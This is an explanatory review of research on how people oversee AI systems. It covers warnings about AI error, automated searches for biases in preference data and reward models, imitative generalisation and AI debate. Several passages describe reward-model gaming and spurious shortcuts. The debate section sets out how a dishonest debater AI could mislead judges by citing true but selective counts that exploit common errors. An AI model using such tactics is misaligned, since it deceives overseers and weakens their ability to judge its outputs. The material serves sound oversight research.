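Answers with lists are better by 10 points in both groups, but the overall rates hide this because most of the lists were in answers to hard questions. Difficulty conceals a relationship here, whereas in the citations example it created one that disappeared within each group. An overseer can't tell from the overall rates whether difficulty has created a relationship, concealed one or done neither.

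Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases in each comparison. Only five hard questions got an answer in paragraphs. If one more of those five answers had been good, the rate would have been 80% instead of 60%, and the difference would have reversed. The screen therefore needs to show the counts for each group as well as the percentages.

The groups should appear without a click, given what happened to people who didn't use the filters in Kale and colleagues' experiment. The label should also say "difference" and not "effect", because people infer causes even from basic charts of correlations (*Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, 2024).

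### Warnings that an AI system can be wrong

A warning might reduce deference to a system's advice, which better tables don't address, and it takes much less work than collecting counts. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with the tissue-classification task they had used in 2023. The simulated AI system was again wrong about all 10 samples of one type among the first 60, and participants then classified 25 more without it.

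The first experiment tested two ways of giving the same information. Of 175 students, 64 read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about accuracy. (The true error rate was 16.7%.)

The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems are not infallible and that "they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations".

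The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never received advice. The table shows how often each group misclassified the type of sample on which the AI was wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across the groups whose AI wrongly reported disease and those whose AI missed it, because the kind of error made no reliable difference.

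| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase, all working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: AI, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: AI, no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: AI, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: No AI, general warning | 4% | 6% |

In every experiment, warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones, but the size of the benefit varied. In the first, the only reliable difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, during the second half of the advice. On average, the "20% wrong" group also made fewer errors than the "80% correct" group, but that difference could be chance. The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while people had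 the advice.

In the third experiment, people who received both AI advice and a warning still made about eight times as many of these errors as people without AI advice. The task was easy, so the advice could not help much on the other samples to make up for these errors.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over into their own decisions. When everyone worked alone in the third experiment, the unwarned group made reliably more errors than the group that had never had advice, and the warned group didn't. But the warned group's error rate was still more than twice the no-advice group's (15% against 6%), and it didn't differ reliably from the unwarned group's. In the first two experiments, warnings made no reliable difference to how people classified the ambiguous samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells.

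Knowing how often the system failed wasn't enough to keep people from making errors. In the first experiment, students who were given no error rate estimated it at 22%, closer to the truth than either group that was given one, but they made the most errors. An overall rate also doesn't show the pattern of failures, because the system was wrong on all 10 samples of one type and none of the other 50. A more useful warning would name that type and give both rates, though someone would first have to check enough of the advice to find the pattern.

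Warnings can also make people distrust a sound system. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

### Early examples, effort and pay

An organisation could also try to make people check more carefully by changing the task itself. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested three such changes with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers assigned each change at random and measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

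**Early examples.** The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged later figures. Three early errors may not be enough to make people suspicious, especially if the errors go unnoticed.

In a study by Beck and colleagues, half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. This made them more reluctant to mark figures as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to type anything, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics. The missed errors still matter when they do more harm than false alarms. The researchers suggest having one group mark the errors and another correct them.

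Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer didn't improve accuracy. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, so a larger or more certain reward might work better.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than these changes did. Fewer than half of the participants had reported their attitudes, in a survey a week earlier. Among those who had, people with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so a confounder might explain part of this relationship.

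The kind of error also mattered. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure, and extra motivation can't help people much with errors they don't know how to recognise.

### How far the results carry over

The checking study provides little evidence about how well overseers judge covariation, because participants could compare each figure with the table in front of them. Its results on effort and pay apply most directly to reviewers who check one output at a time. A reviewer looking for a bias across hundreds of outputs needs counts, no matter how much effort they put into each one.

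The experiments with tables and charts are closer to that task, but their participants could take the data for granted, because a plant had either grown or died. In the bulleted-list example, a rater has to decide which answers are good, and one who overrates lists will put too many of them in the "good" column. The screen would then show rates calculated correctly from biased labels. Blind checks by experts on a sample of the answers could expose this bias, but a better layout could not.

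In most of these experiments, participants were also told in advance which relationship to judge, such as the effect of a fertilizer, a substance or a treatment. In Kale and colleagues' experiments, the only other factor was a gene, which every display included. An overseer often starts with many answers and no particular suspicion. If 50 features of the answers are recorded, there are 50 possible tables comparing a feature with answer quality. Splitting each table by each of the other 49 features would give another 2,450, and the feature that matters may not have been recorded.

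## Automated searches that report the relationships in words

A table can show whether lists are associated with good answers, but only if someone thinks to check lists. Researchers have built software that identifies features to check. It searches thousands of responses for differences and measures how each difference relates to an outcome, such as which response people chose. The overseer gets a short list of relationships described in words, for example that responses which refuse a request are chosen less often, and decides which are a problem.

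The software does the remembering and counting, which people do poorly. People still have to decide whether a feature it names should matter, as the clinician could with the priest's visits.

### From thousands of comparisons to a short list

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed such a method for preference data. It has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one response's vector from the other's gives a vector for the difference between them.
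2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rewrite each difference using a set of 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. It has to rebuild the original vector from those few numbers, so it learns the most consistent ways in which the responses differ. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it and negative if response B does.
3. A language model reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the two responses, such as "uses emojis".
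4. Another language model tests the description on 300 new pairs. For each pair, it says which response fits the description better, or that neither does. The method keeps a description only if these answers correlate reliably with the feature's values.
5. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices when the difference in length stays the same:

probability that A wins = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

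Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. The method then converts β into a change in win rate, which is like ΔP with length held constant. This change is the rate at which A wins when A has more of the feature, minus the rate at which A wins when B has more of it. For example, the 55% preference for a friendly opening line is a change of 10 percentage points (55% minus 45%).

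The first four steps don't use people's choices. They show which preferences a dataset can reveal, because if both responses always contain a list, the choices can't show whether people prefer lists. In PRISM, the responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In another dataset, Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses that were meant to reflect diverse values, and these differed more in topic.

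Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. They explain in the 2026 version of the paper that the vectors are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The method therefore can't show an overseer whether raters reward confident mistakes.

### What people's choices rewarded

Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture by using them to predict people's choices and comparing the result with a reward model trained on the same data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average and the reward model 0.766. Across five datasets, the features achieved an average of 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. The share was 93% for LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous AI responses, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, an older dataset for training assistants to be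 helpful and harmless. An overseer who read only the list of features for HH-RLHF would miss most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset.

The table shows some of the features.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
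| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role play | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |

A change of −31 points means that a refusal wins about 35% of the time against a response of the same length that doesn't refuse. The researchers read the comparisons with the largest values for this feature and found that the losing response had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, while the winner often contained unsafe content. Raters in HH-RLHF tended to prefer refusals. A developer who combined the two datasets would train a model on contradictory signals, and could not detect the conflict from the size or average quality of either dataset.

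Raters in Community Alignment tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability, possibly because the advice was irrelevant. Reading the comparisons showed that the topic usually had nothing to do with the question. The figure alone suggests that the raters dislike environmentalism, but 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

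The method also shows that raters disagree about bulleted lists. In Community Alignment, paragraphs lowered the win rate by 48 points compared with bullet points, so a list would win about three times in four. But raters differed more on this preference than on any other, and the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A model trained on the pooled choices would give those people lists too.

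### Changing the labels

Once a person has decided that a relationship is harmful, they can use the features to find the comparisons to correct. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in the 1,000 LMArena comparisons with the largest values for the refusal feature. They then trained a small reward model on the corrected data and tested it on a public benchmark.

The reward model trained on the original choices picked the safe response in 8.9% of the safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on the swapped labels raised this to 46.2%. Performance in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't clearly change.

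The software could find the comparisons but could not determine whether the raters were wrong. If many of the refusals had been needless, the same swap would have taught the model to refuse harmless requests. The corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

### Principles that reproduce the choices

An earlier method works with written statements from the start. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses by a list of written principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by searching for a short list of principles that would reproduce choices people have already made.

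A language model reads one comparison at a time and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each principle to the comparisons, and the software counts how often it leads to the choice people made. The method drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons, and ranks the rest by the number of right choices minus the number of wrong ones.

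The method tests the final list by having a language model use it to judge comparisons that were not used to write it. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a dataset, so that the response people had liked less was marked as preferred. A model given principles drawn from 324 of these comparisons agreed with the reversed choice in 61% of the others, compared with 34% without the principles. The principles therefore contained information about the choices that the model would not have guessed from its own preferences.

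The researchers call the list a "lossy" summary and note that it isn't unique. If longer answers are usually more detailed, "select the longer answer" and "select the more detailed answer" could reproduce the raters' choices about equally well. An overseer can't tell from how well the rules fit which one the raters had in mind, if either.

The ranking also favours principles that apply often. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons. A principle that applies to 500 and is right on 275 of them scores 50, while one that applies to 120 and is right on 80 of them scores 40. The second is right more often when it applies (67% against 55%), but it ranks lower. A rare and dangerous preference could therefore end up near the bottom of the list or below the 10% cutoff.

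Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's top ten features or principles per dataset. With length held constant, 43 of their own 50 features were reliably related to people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena and tended to be general, such as answering with "creativity and clarity". In a regression that included both sets, 34 features and 21 principles still helped predict people's choices, and on one dataset the principles did better. An overseer could therefore learn something from running both methods.

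### Whether a model uses the feature

Both methods describe a dataset, but a model trained on that data may or may not rely on the features they find. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for such features and also tests whether models that sort texts into categories rely on them.

A language model reads examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that might predict the labels. It writes each pattern as a small program that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The software runs every program on the training data and makes a two-by-two table for each pair of pattern and label. It keeps the patterns that are reliably related to a label in two separate parts of the data.

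Next, the software looks at texts that have the pattern but not its usual label. These are like the photographs of cows on sand. If the model still tends to give the usual label, the software has a language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. If the model then gives the label a lower probability, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search found ten patterns in the training data. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold. An overseer who looked only at the table would probably have thought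 the models used it as a shortcut.

In two sets of film reviews, the search found words that were associated with positive or negative labels, but rewriting the reviews to remove those words hardly changed the model's predictions. Such words express the opinion that the model is supposed to detect. Since the rewriting had to preserve that opinion, the model could presumably still recognise it from the rest of the text.

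This is stronger evidence of reliance than a correlation or a heat map, for the same reason that adding a tag to X-rays is. But the rewriting can change more than the pattern. In a check of 100 rewritten texts, 94 still had the right label. When several patterns occur in the same text, the software removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate the effect of any one. The search also can't find features that are hard to write as a yes-or-no program, such as topic or tone.

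Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first part of the search on preference data. It found relationships with length, formatting and apologetic refusals, but the researchers had no model to test, so these findings apply only to the data.

### False findings from a wide search

A search that tests many features will find some relationships by chance. Suppose none of 32 features is related to people's choices. If the software reports every relationship that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, it will report 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 false findings on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The language model will describe a false finding as clearly as a real one, and an overseer may easily think of a reason for it.

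The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This makes slight preferences harder to detect. For example, distinguishing a 55% preference from chance takes about 1,000 comparisons instead of about 400. Only comparisons in which the responses differ in that feature count, so if they differ only 9% of the time, the dataset needs about 11,000 comparisons. That is too many for one rater to provide but small for a public dataset.

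*UNMASK* uses a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It also repeats the tests on data it had set aside. This matters because a search can adapt to the data in ways that the number of final tests doesn't reflect.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) shows that many findings from an automated search can fail when they are tested again. A language model looks at responses and their reward scores and suggests features that the reward model may favour. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature, and the software records how the scores change. The researchers look for features that raise the score but that a separate AI judge considers bad. They ran the search on a leading open reward model across 20 topics and found 17 candidates that passed a Bonferroni correction and a check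 by the researchers. Ten of the 17 held up in a stricter test on new data.

One relationship that held up was a preference for three spaces between words when users asked the assistant for its political opinions. Few overseers would have thought to check for this. The search found it because one sampled response contained a typing error, which led the language model to suggest typing errors, then repeated words and finally extra spaces.

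Another of the 10 was advice to see a mental health professional, given to users whose belief in a conspiracy theory was distressing them. The AI judge preferred responses without this advice, but many people would want an assistant to give it. The test can show that the reward model favours the advice, but not whether that is a fault.

A search can also miss rare habits. With only 32 features to describe all the differences between responses, it would probably overlook one as rare as ChatGPT's early mentions of goblins.

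### Correlations under confident labels

Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause people's choices. Their regression controls only for length. The 19-point advantage of formatting on LMArena could therefore come partly from better models also using more formatting, as in the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed.

A developer can still treat the correlation as a warning about what training might reward, but can't conclude from it that people like formatting or that adding it would please them.

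The descriptions can also be wrong. A feature is a pattern in numbers, and a phrase such as "refuses user's request" captures only part of it. The test on 300 new pairs removes descriptions that don't fit at all, but it is easy to pass. After correcting for 32 features, a description passes if its correlation with the feature is about 0.18, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature's values. Movva and colleagues report that most descriptions fit well, but they treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with high, middling and low values.

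They also compared the descriptions with the reasons that raters in Community Alignment wrote for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 reasons matched at least one of the four features active for that pair. The figure was 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random, so about half as many matches would have occurred by chance. The features therefore capture some of the reasons raters gave.

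### Why software should do the counting

An overseer could instead ask a language model to read the data and report which variables are related. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested three models on the kind of problem that psychologists give to people. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, showing whether each patient had taken a treatment and whether they had recovered. The treatment made no difference in any of the lists. The models rated its effectiveness on a scale where 0, the lowest rating, meant that it didn't work.

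| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

These models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Carro and colleagues also note that the models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, and that they didn't prompt the models to reason step by step. The size of the error may therefore be different in newer systems. But a few lines of code can calculate the two recovery rates exactly, so there is no need to rely on a model's impression of them.

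The searches mostly use language models to suggest features, describe them and judge one text or pair at a time, and ordinary software to calculate the relationship. The language models' judgments can still be biased. If a model tends to call any good response "clear", its labels will create a relationship between clarity and winning, and the software will report it. A program that checks whether a text contains "never" can't make this mistake, which is an advantage of the yes-or-no patterns in *UNMASK*.

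### Whether people oversee better with the results

Developers of these tools mostly measure how the tools affect the models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derives six ways of gaming a reward model from 50 pairs of responses, then uses those six to retrain the model. *BiasReducer* (2026) finds the features a reward model is sensitive to and adjusts the model automatically. Both report better benchmark scores, but a person who reads the lists they produce might still draw the wrong conclusions.

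Movva and colleagues asked three machine-learning researchers from outside the project to rate 47 features that predicted people's choices. By median rating, all 47 were easy to interpret and 41 were helpful, meaning that someone studying the dataset would want to explore them further. The paper calls this a basic "sniff test". The ratings show that the list seemed useful to experts, but the raters didn't have to find a problem or predict how a model would behave.

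People can prefer a corrected summary of their tastes even when the corrections don't improve predictions of their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had about 900 people make 20 choices each, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some of them read what a model had inferred about their preferences and could correct it. The study tested two ways of making corrections for each type of choice. In three of the four combinations, the corrections made predictions of people's other choices 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate. In the fourth, where people could only accept or remove statements about films, accuracy didn't improve, but people still clearly preferred the corrected summary.

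Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked whether people drew true conclusions from tools that sort an image model's errors into groups that seem to have something in common. The model detected objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object.

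Students were right 35% of the time when they saw random errors, 49% when they saw groups from a tool called PlaneSpot, and 73% when they saw groups from another tool, Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically reliable. The researchers could test only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching images for the rest.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the group of images looked consistent. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. The three students who looked at each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

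The tools select for errors, so they show many cases from cell a, where the feature is present and the model is wrong, and few from cell b, where the feature is present and the model is right. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains both by day and by night. In 200 night photographs of trains, it misses 60. A tool could group 20 of those, and people who saw that group would conclude that the model fails at night, although darkness makes no difference. Some students asked to see more images to check their descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let people test their ideas immediately and show them counterexamples.

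Even a correct description may not be enough. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 people detected fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had AI advice, and some had both the advice and a note whenever an item was of a type the AI often got wrong. The notes were accurate because the researchers controlled the AI's answers.

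People with the notes did better than people working alone in two of the three tasks, but they weren't reliably more accurate overall than people who had only the advice in any of the tasks. With birds, the notes helped people correct the AI when it confused two kinds of woodpecker. With hotel reviews, the notes didn't help people judge the flagged reviews, and people did better than those working alone because they followed the AI on the others. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know what to do about it. However, each review was either genuine or fake, and the AI was right about only 20% of those with more than three exclamation marks, so people could have been right about 80% of them by reversing its answer.

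## Dividing the judgement into questions people can answer

The people who checked hotel reviews knew which ones the AI often got wrong, but they still couldn't judge those reviews well. One possible remedy is decomposition, dividing a judgement that is too hard for a person into smaller questions and combining the answers. It works best when people can answer each question reliably and know how to combine the answers.

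### Four counts that people can check

ΔP is easy to divide in this way. To find out whether an assistant's answers are good more often when they include a list, an overseer needs to know whether each answer has a list and whether it is good. Many people or models can each label a few answers. Software then counts the answers in each of the four cells and calculates ΔP. An auditor can check the labels by redoing a random sample.

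Scattered labelling mistakes do limited harm. Suppose raters mislabel a share e of the good answers as bad and the same share of the bad answers as good, whether or not there is a list. Then on average:

measured ΔP = (1 − 2e) × true ΔP

If e is 10%, a true ΔP of 0.5 shrinks to 0.4, and a true ΔP of 0 stays at 0. Mistakes that favour lists are worse because they can create the appearance of a relationship where there is none. In the bulleted-list example, 60 of 80 answers with lists and 15 of 20 without were good, which is 75% of each group. If raters labelled 4 of the 20 bad answers with lists as good, the share of answers with lists labelled good would rise to 64 of 80, or 80%, and ΔP would rise from 0 to 0.05.

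A more basic limitation is that someone has to choose a feature before anyone can count it. Automated searches can suggest features, but a network trained on millions of examples may rely on thousands of weak relationships, too many for a short list to cover. Overseers would then need a way to judge everything the network has learned, including relationships that nobody has named.

### Searching for instructions that people find plausible

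Imitative generalisation is a proposed way to divide the judgement into questions people can answer when a dataset is too large for a person to read. Paul Christiano devised the method, and Beth Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, using an example about dog breeds.

Every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in a new, unlabelled set stand on grass. The people available to label the new photographs can recognise dogs but can't tell the breeds apart. A network trained in the ordinary way might learn a shortcut and label a picture "husky" whenever its bottom half is white.

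In imitative generalisation, the machine instead searches for written instructions, called z, that a person could use to label the photographs. It looks for the z with the highest score:

score = ln P(z) + Σ ln P(label | photograph, z)

P(z) is the person's prior probability that the instructions z are true. The second part measures how well the instructions fit the labelled photographs. It is the sum, over all the photographs, of the logarithm of the probability that a person who assumed z was true would give to the correct label.

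Suppose there are 200 labelled photographs of dogs and two candidate instructions. A person using either instruction would give each correct label a probability of 0.95. But the person thinks breeds are 100 times more likely to differ in how the dogs look than in the ground they stand on.

| | "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" | "A husky is a dog on white ground" |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | ln 0.01 = −4.6 | ln 0.0001 = −9.2 |
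| Fit to 200 photographs | 200 × ln 0.95 = −10.3 | 200 × ln 0.95 = −10.3 |
| Score | −14.9 | −19.5 |

The two sets of instructions fit the photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. People then use the chosen instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs, including huskies on grass. A final model learns from these labels and labels the rest. It only has to generalise from a random sample to other photographs of the same kind, because the people following the instructions have already dealt with the change from snow to grass.

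People couldn't score every candidate a machine might try, so two more models learn to predict their judgements. One predicts how plausible people would find a set of instructions, and the other predicts how they would label a photograph if they assumed the instructions were true. For this training, people can compare two candidates and choose the more plausible one instead of stating exact probabilities. As the search moves on to new instructions, people judge some of those too, to keep the models' predictions reliable.

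The method spares people much of what they do badly when they judge covariation, because they consider one photograph or one set of instructions at a time and software adds up the results. But they still supply the prior, which reflects their expectations about which things go together.

### When the prior is wrong

A person's prior might instead favour the wrong rule, as the clinicians' expectations did in the Chapmans' research. Suppose that a person considers a false rule 100 times as probable as the true one, and that each case is 1.05 times as probable under the true rule. After n cases, the odds in favour of the true rule are:

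1.05ⁿ/100

These odds pass 1 at the 95th case, since ln 100/ln 1.05 is about 94.4. After 200 cases, they are about 170 to 1 in favour of the true rule. A moderate amount of weak evidence can therefore outweigh a strong but mistaken expectation.

This only works if the cases distinguish between the rules. A husky on snow is equally probable under both of the rules in Barnes's example, so such photographs don't change the odds, and even a million of them would leave a mistaken prior at 100 to 1. A husky on grass is much more informative. If a person would give the label "husky" a probability of 0.95 under the true rule and 0.05 under the false one, each photograph multiplies the odds by 19, and two are enough to overturn the prior.

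A developer who suspects that the prior is wrong therefore needs cases that break the usual pattern. These are easy to find when someone has already thought of both rules. If nobody has thought of the true rule, the search has to find it, and people have to recognise it as plausible enough to consider.

### Instructions too long to read

Barnes describes imitative generalisation as a research proposal, not a finished algorithm, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what z should be. If z is a long text, searching for a good one is hard, because small changes to a sentence don't give the smooth improvement that ordinary training relies on. Writing down everything a vision model has learned about images would take an extremely long text. Some of it may be impossible to put into words, and people might find instructions about how proteins fold much harder to use than instructions about dogs.

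Barnes therefore considers using a neural network with written notes as z. A note might say that one part of the network detects pointed ears and another detects huskies. The person can then use the network's results without knowing how it detects an ear. But a note could wrongly call a part that detects snow a "husky detector", and the part would do just as well on the labelled photographs. A person could catch this error by seeing that snow activates the part but ears, tail and fur do not, but only if the network is simple enough to inspect.

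A long z also makes the prior hard to judge. Suppose z contains 1,000 statements and a person is 99% sure of each. If the statements are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99%. The person's confidence in each statement is the same in both cases, so judging the statements separately isn't enough to tell how plausible z is as a whole.

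### Debate

Barnes hopes debate could help people use instructions that are too long to read. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Its advocates hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one, which would make honesty the best way to win.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument as a tree. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on still smaller ones, until the questions are simple enough for a person to answer. If every claim rests on 10 others and there are five levels below the main claim, the tree ends in 100,000 questions. The debaters follow only one path through the tree, choosing at each level which claim to dispute, and the person answers only the question at the end of that path. If both debaters are skilled and can foresee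 where each path leads, the result shows who would have won if the person had judged the whole tree.

In the bulleted-list example, one debater might claim that answers with lists tend to be better and point out that "list and good" is the largest of the four cells. The other could reply that 60 of 80 is the same rate as 15 of 20. Most judges will answer correctly if they are finally asked whether those two rates are equal, but many will answer wrongly if they are asked whether the same four counts show a relationship.

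Barnes doubts that debate could replace imitative generalisation. A model can answer some questions only because it has learned from a huge dataset. To settle one of these by debate alone, the debaters would have to lead the judge through the evidence in a branch as large as the whole dataset, and they might have to do this for every such question. With imitative generalisation, z already contains the lessons from the data, so the debaters only have to cite the relevant part. This argument applies to knowledge that nobody can reduce to a short calculation. A simple count is a poor example because a judge could check a few lines of code that do the counting.

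Debate can fail when a debater makes an argument so long and tangled that neither side can find the flaw, even though both know there must be one. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate will solve this problem. In the newer form, one debater divides a claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each.

Debates also need judges who don't make serious systematic errors, because judges who make them would reward the debaters for the wrong arguments. Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human judgement will be one of the hardest parts of their plan. They suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, choosing suitable judges, giving them better tools, and letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong.

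### Letting a debater reject some of the judge's answers

Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI set out a version of that last idea in 2025. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a small fraction ε of the questions a judge might answer. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

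If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only when she has an argument that holds up whichever questions Bob picks. Suppose ε is 1%, and 0.4% of the questions people ordinarily face ask them to judge a relationship from four counts. Bob can reject all of those, so Alice has to make her case with other questions, such as whether 75% is more than 75%.

Debaters may steer towards the questions that judges get wrong, so the plan depends on which questions the 1% refers to. Questions about four counts might make up 0.4% of ordinary questions but 40% of the questions that decide debates. Judges who get these questions wrong would then decide a large share of debates wrongly, even if they are wrong on only a tiny share of ordinary questions.

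If developers apply the limit to the questions that come up in debates, Bob can reject only one in 40 of the questions about four counts. Developers can measure how often each kind of question comes up from the debates themselves. If they apply the limit to ordinary questions instead, Bob can reject all the questions about four counts, but somebody has to determine what people are ordinarily asked, which developers may not know.

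A dishonest debater could exploit people's errors in judging covariation because the errors are so regular. It could choose a feature and an outcome that are both common, then cite the many cases that have both, without lying about any count. Overseers could test for this by running trial debates about made-up tables and checking whether the debates tend to end on questions that people misjudge.

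Bob's power to reject answers can also block true claims. A commenter on the proposal worried that the questions relevant to a claim might make up a tiny share of all questions. If only 0.5% of ordinary questions concern hiring, Bob could reject every answer about hiring, and Alice could not establish even a true claim about a hiring tool. One suggestion in the discussion was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. This would give the most protection possible while keeping the debates useful, but people may make more errors than it protects against.

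Bob's rule also poses a practical problem because it has to cover an enormous number of possible questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up. Developers could test the copy on a random sample of ordinary questions to check that it isn't rejecting too much. But Bob would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving leaves open how to avoid this.

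### Two experiments with simple help

Recchia and colleagues tested two much simpler ways of helping people judge an AI system's answers. In both experiments, each question had two possible answers, and the model's own choice was right 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. The questions concerned law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about them.

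In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, both before and after chatting with GPT-3.5 about them. Before the chat, half of them also read an argument the model had written for each of the two possible answers, which amounts to a single-turn debate. In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

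| Experiment | Right without the extra help | Right with it | Right if people had always accepted the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, with or without arguments for both answers | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| Online research, with or without guiding questions | 74% | 73% | 75% |

Neither kind of help reliably improved overall accuracy, but the arguments did make people less deferential to the model. Based on the average shifts, someone who started with 50% confidence in the model's choice would have ended at about 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. People who saw the arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. But the model was right three times out of four, so someone who resists it on every question will also reject many of its right answers.

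The model chose the wrong answer to one question per participant, or 192 in all, and people answered 72 of these correctly. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 20 of the 72, the model had supported the right answer during the chat, so people only had to agree with it. In 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, combined its answers to several questions, or both. Careful questioning therefore accounts for correct answers in at most about a fifth of the 192 cases.

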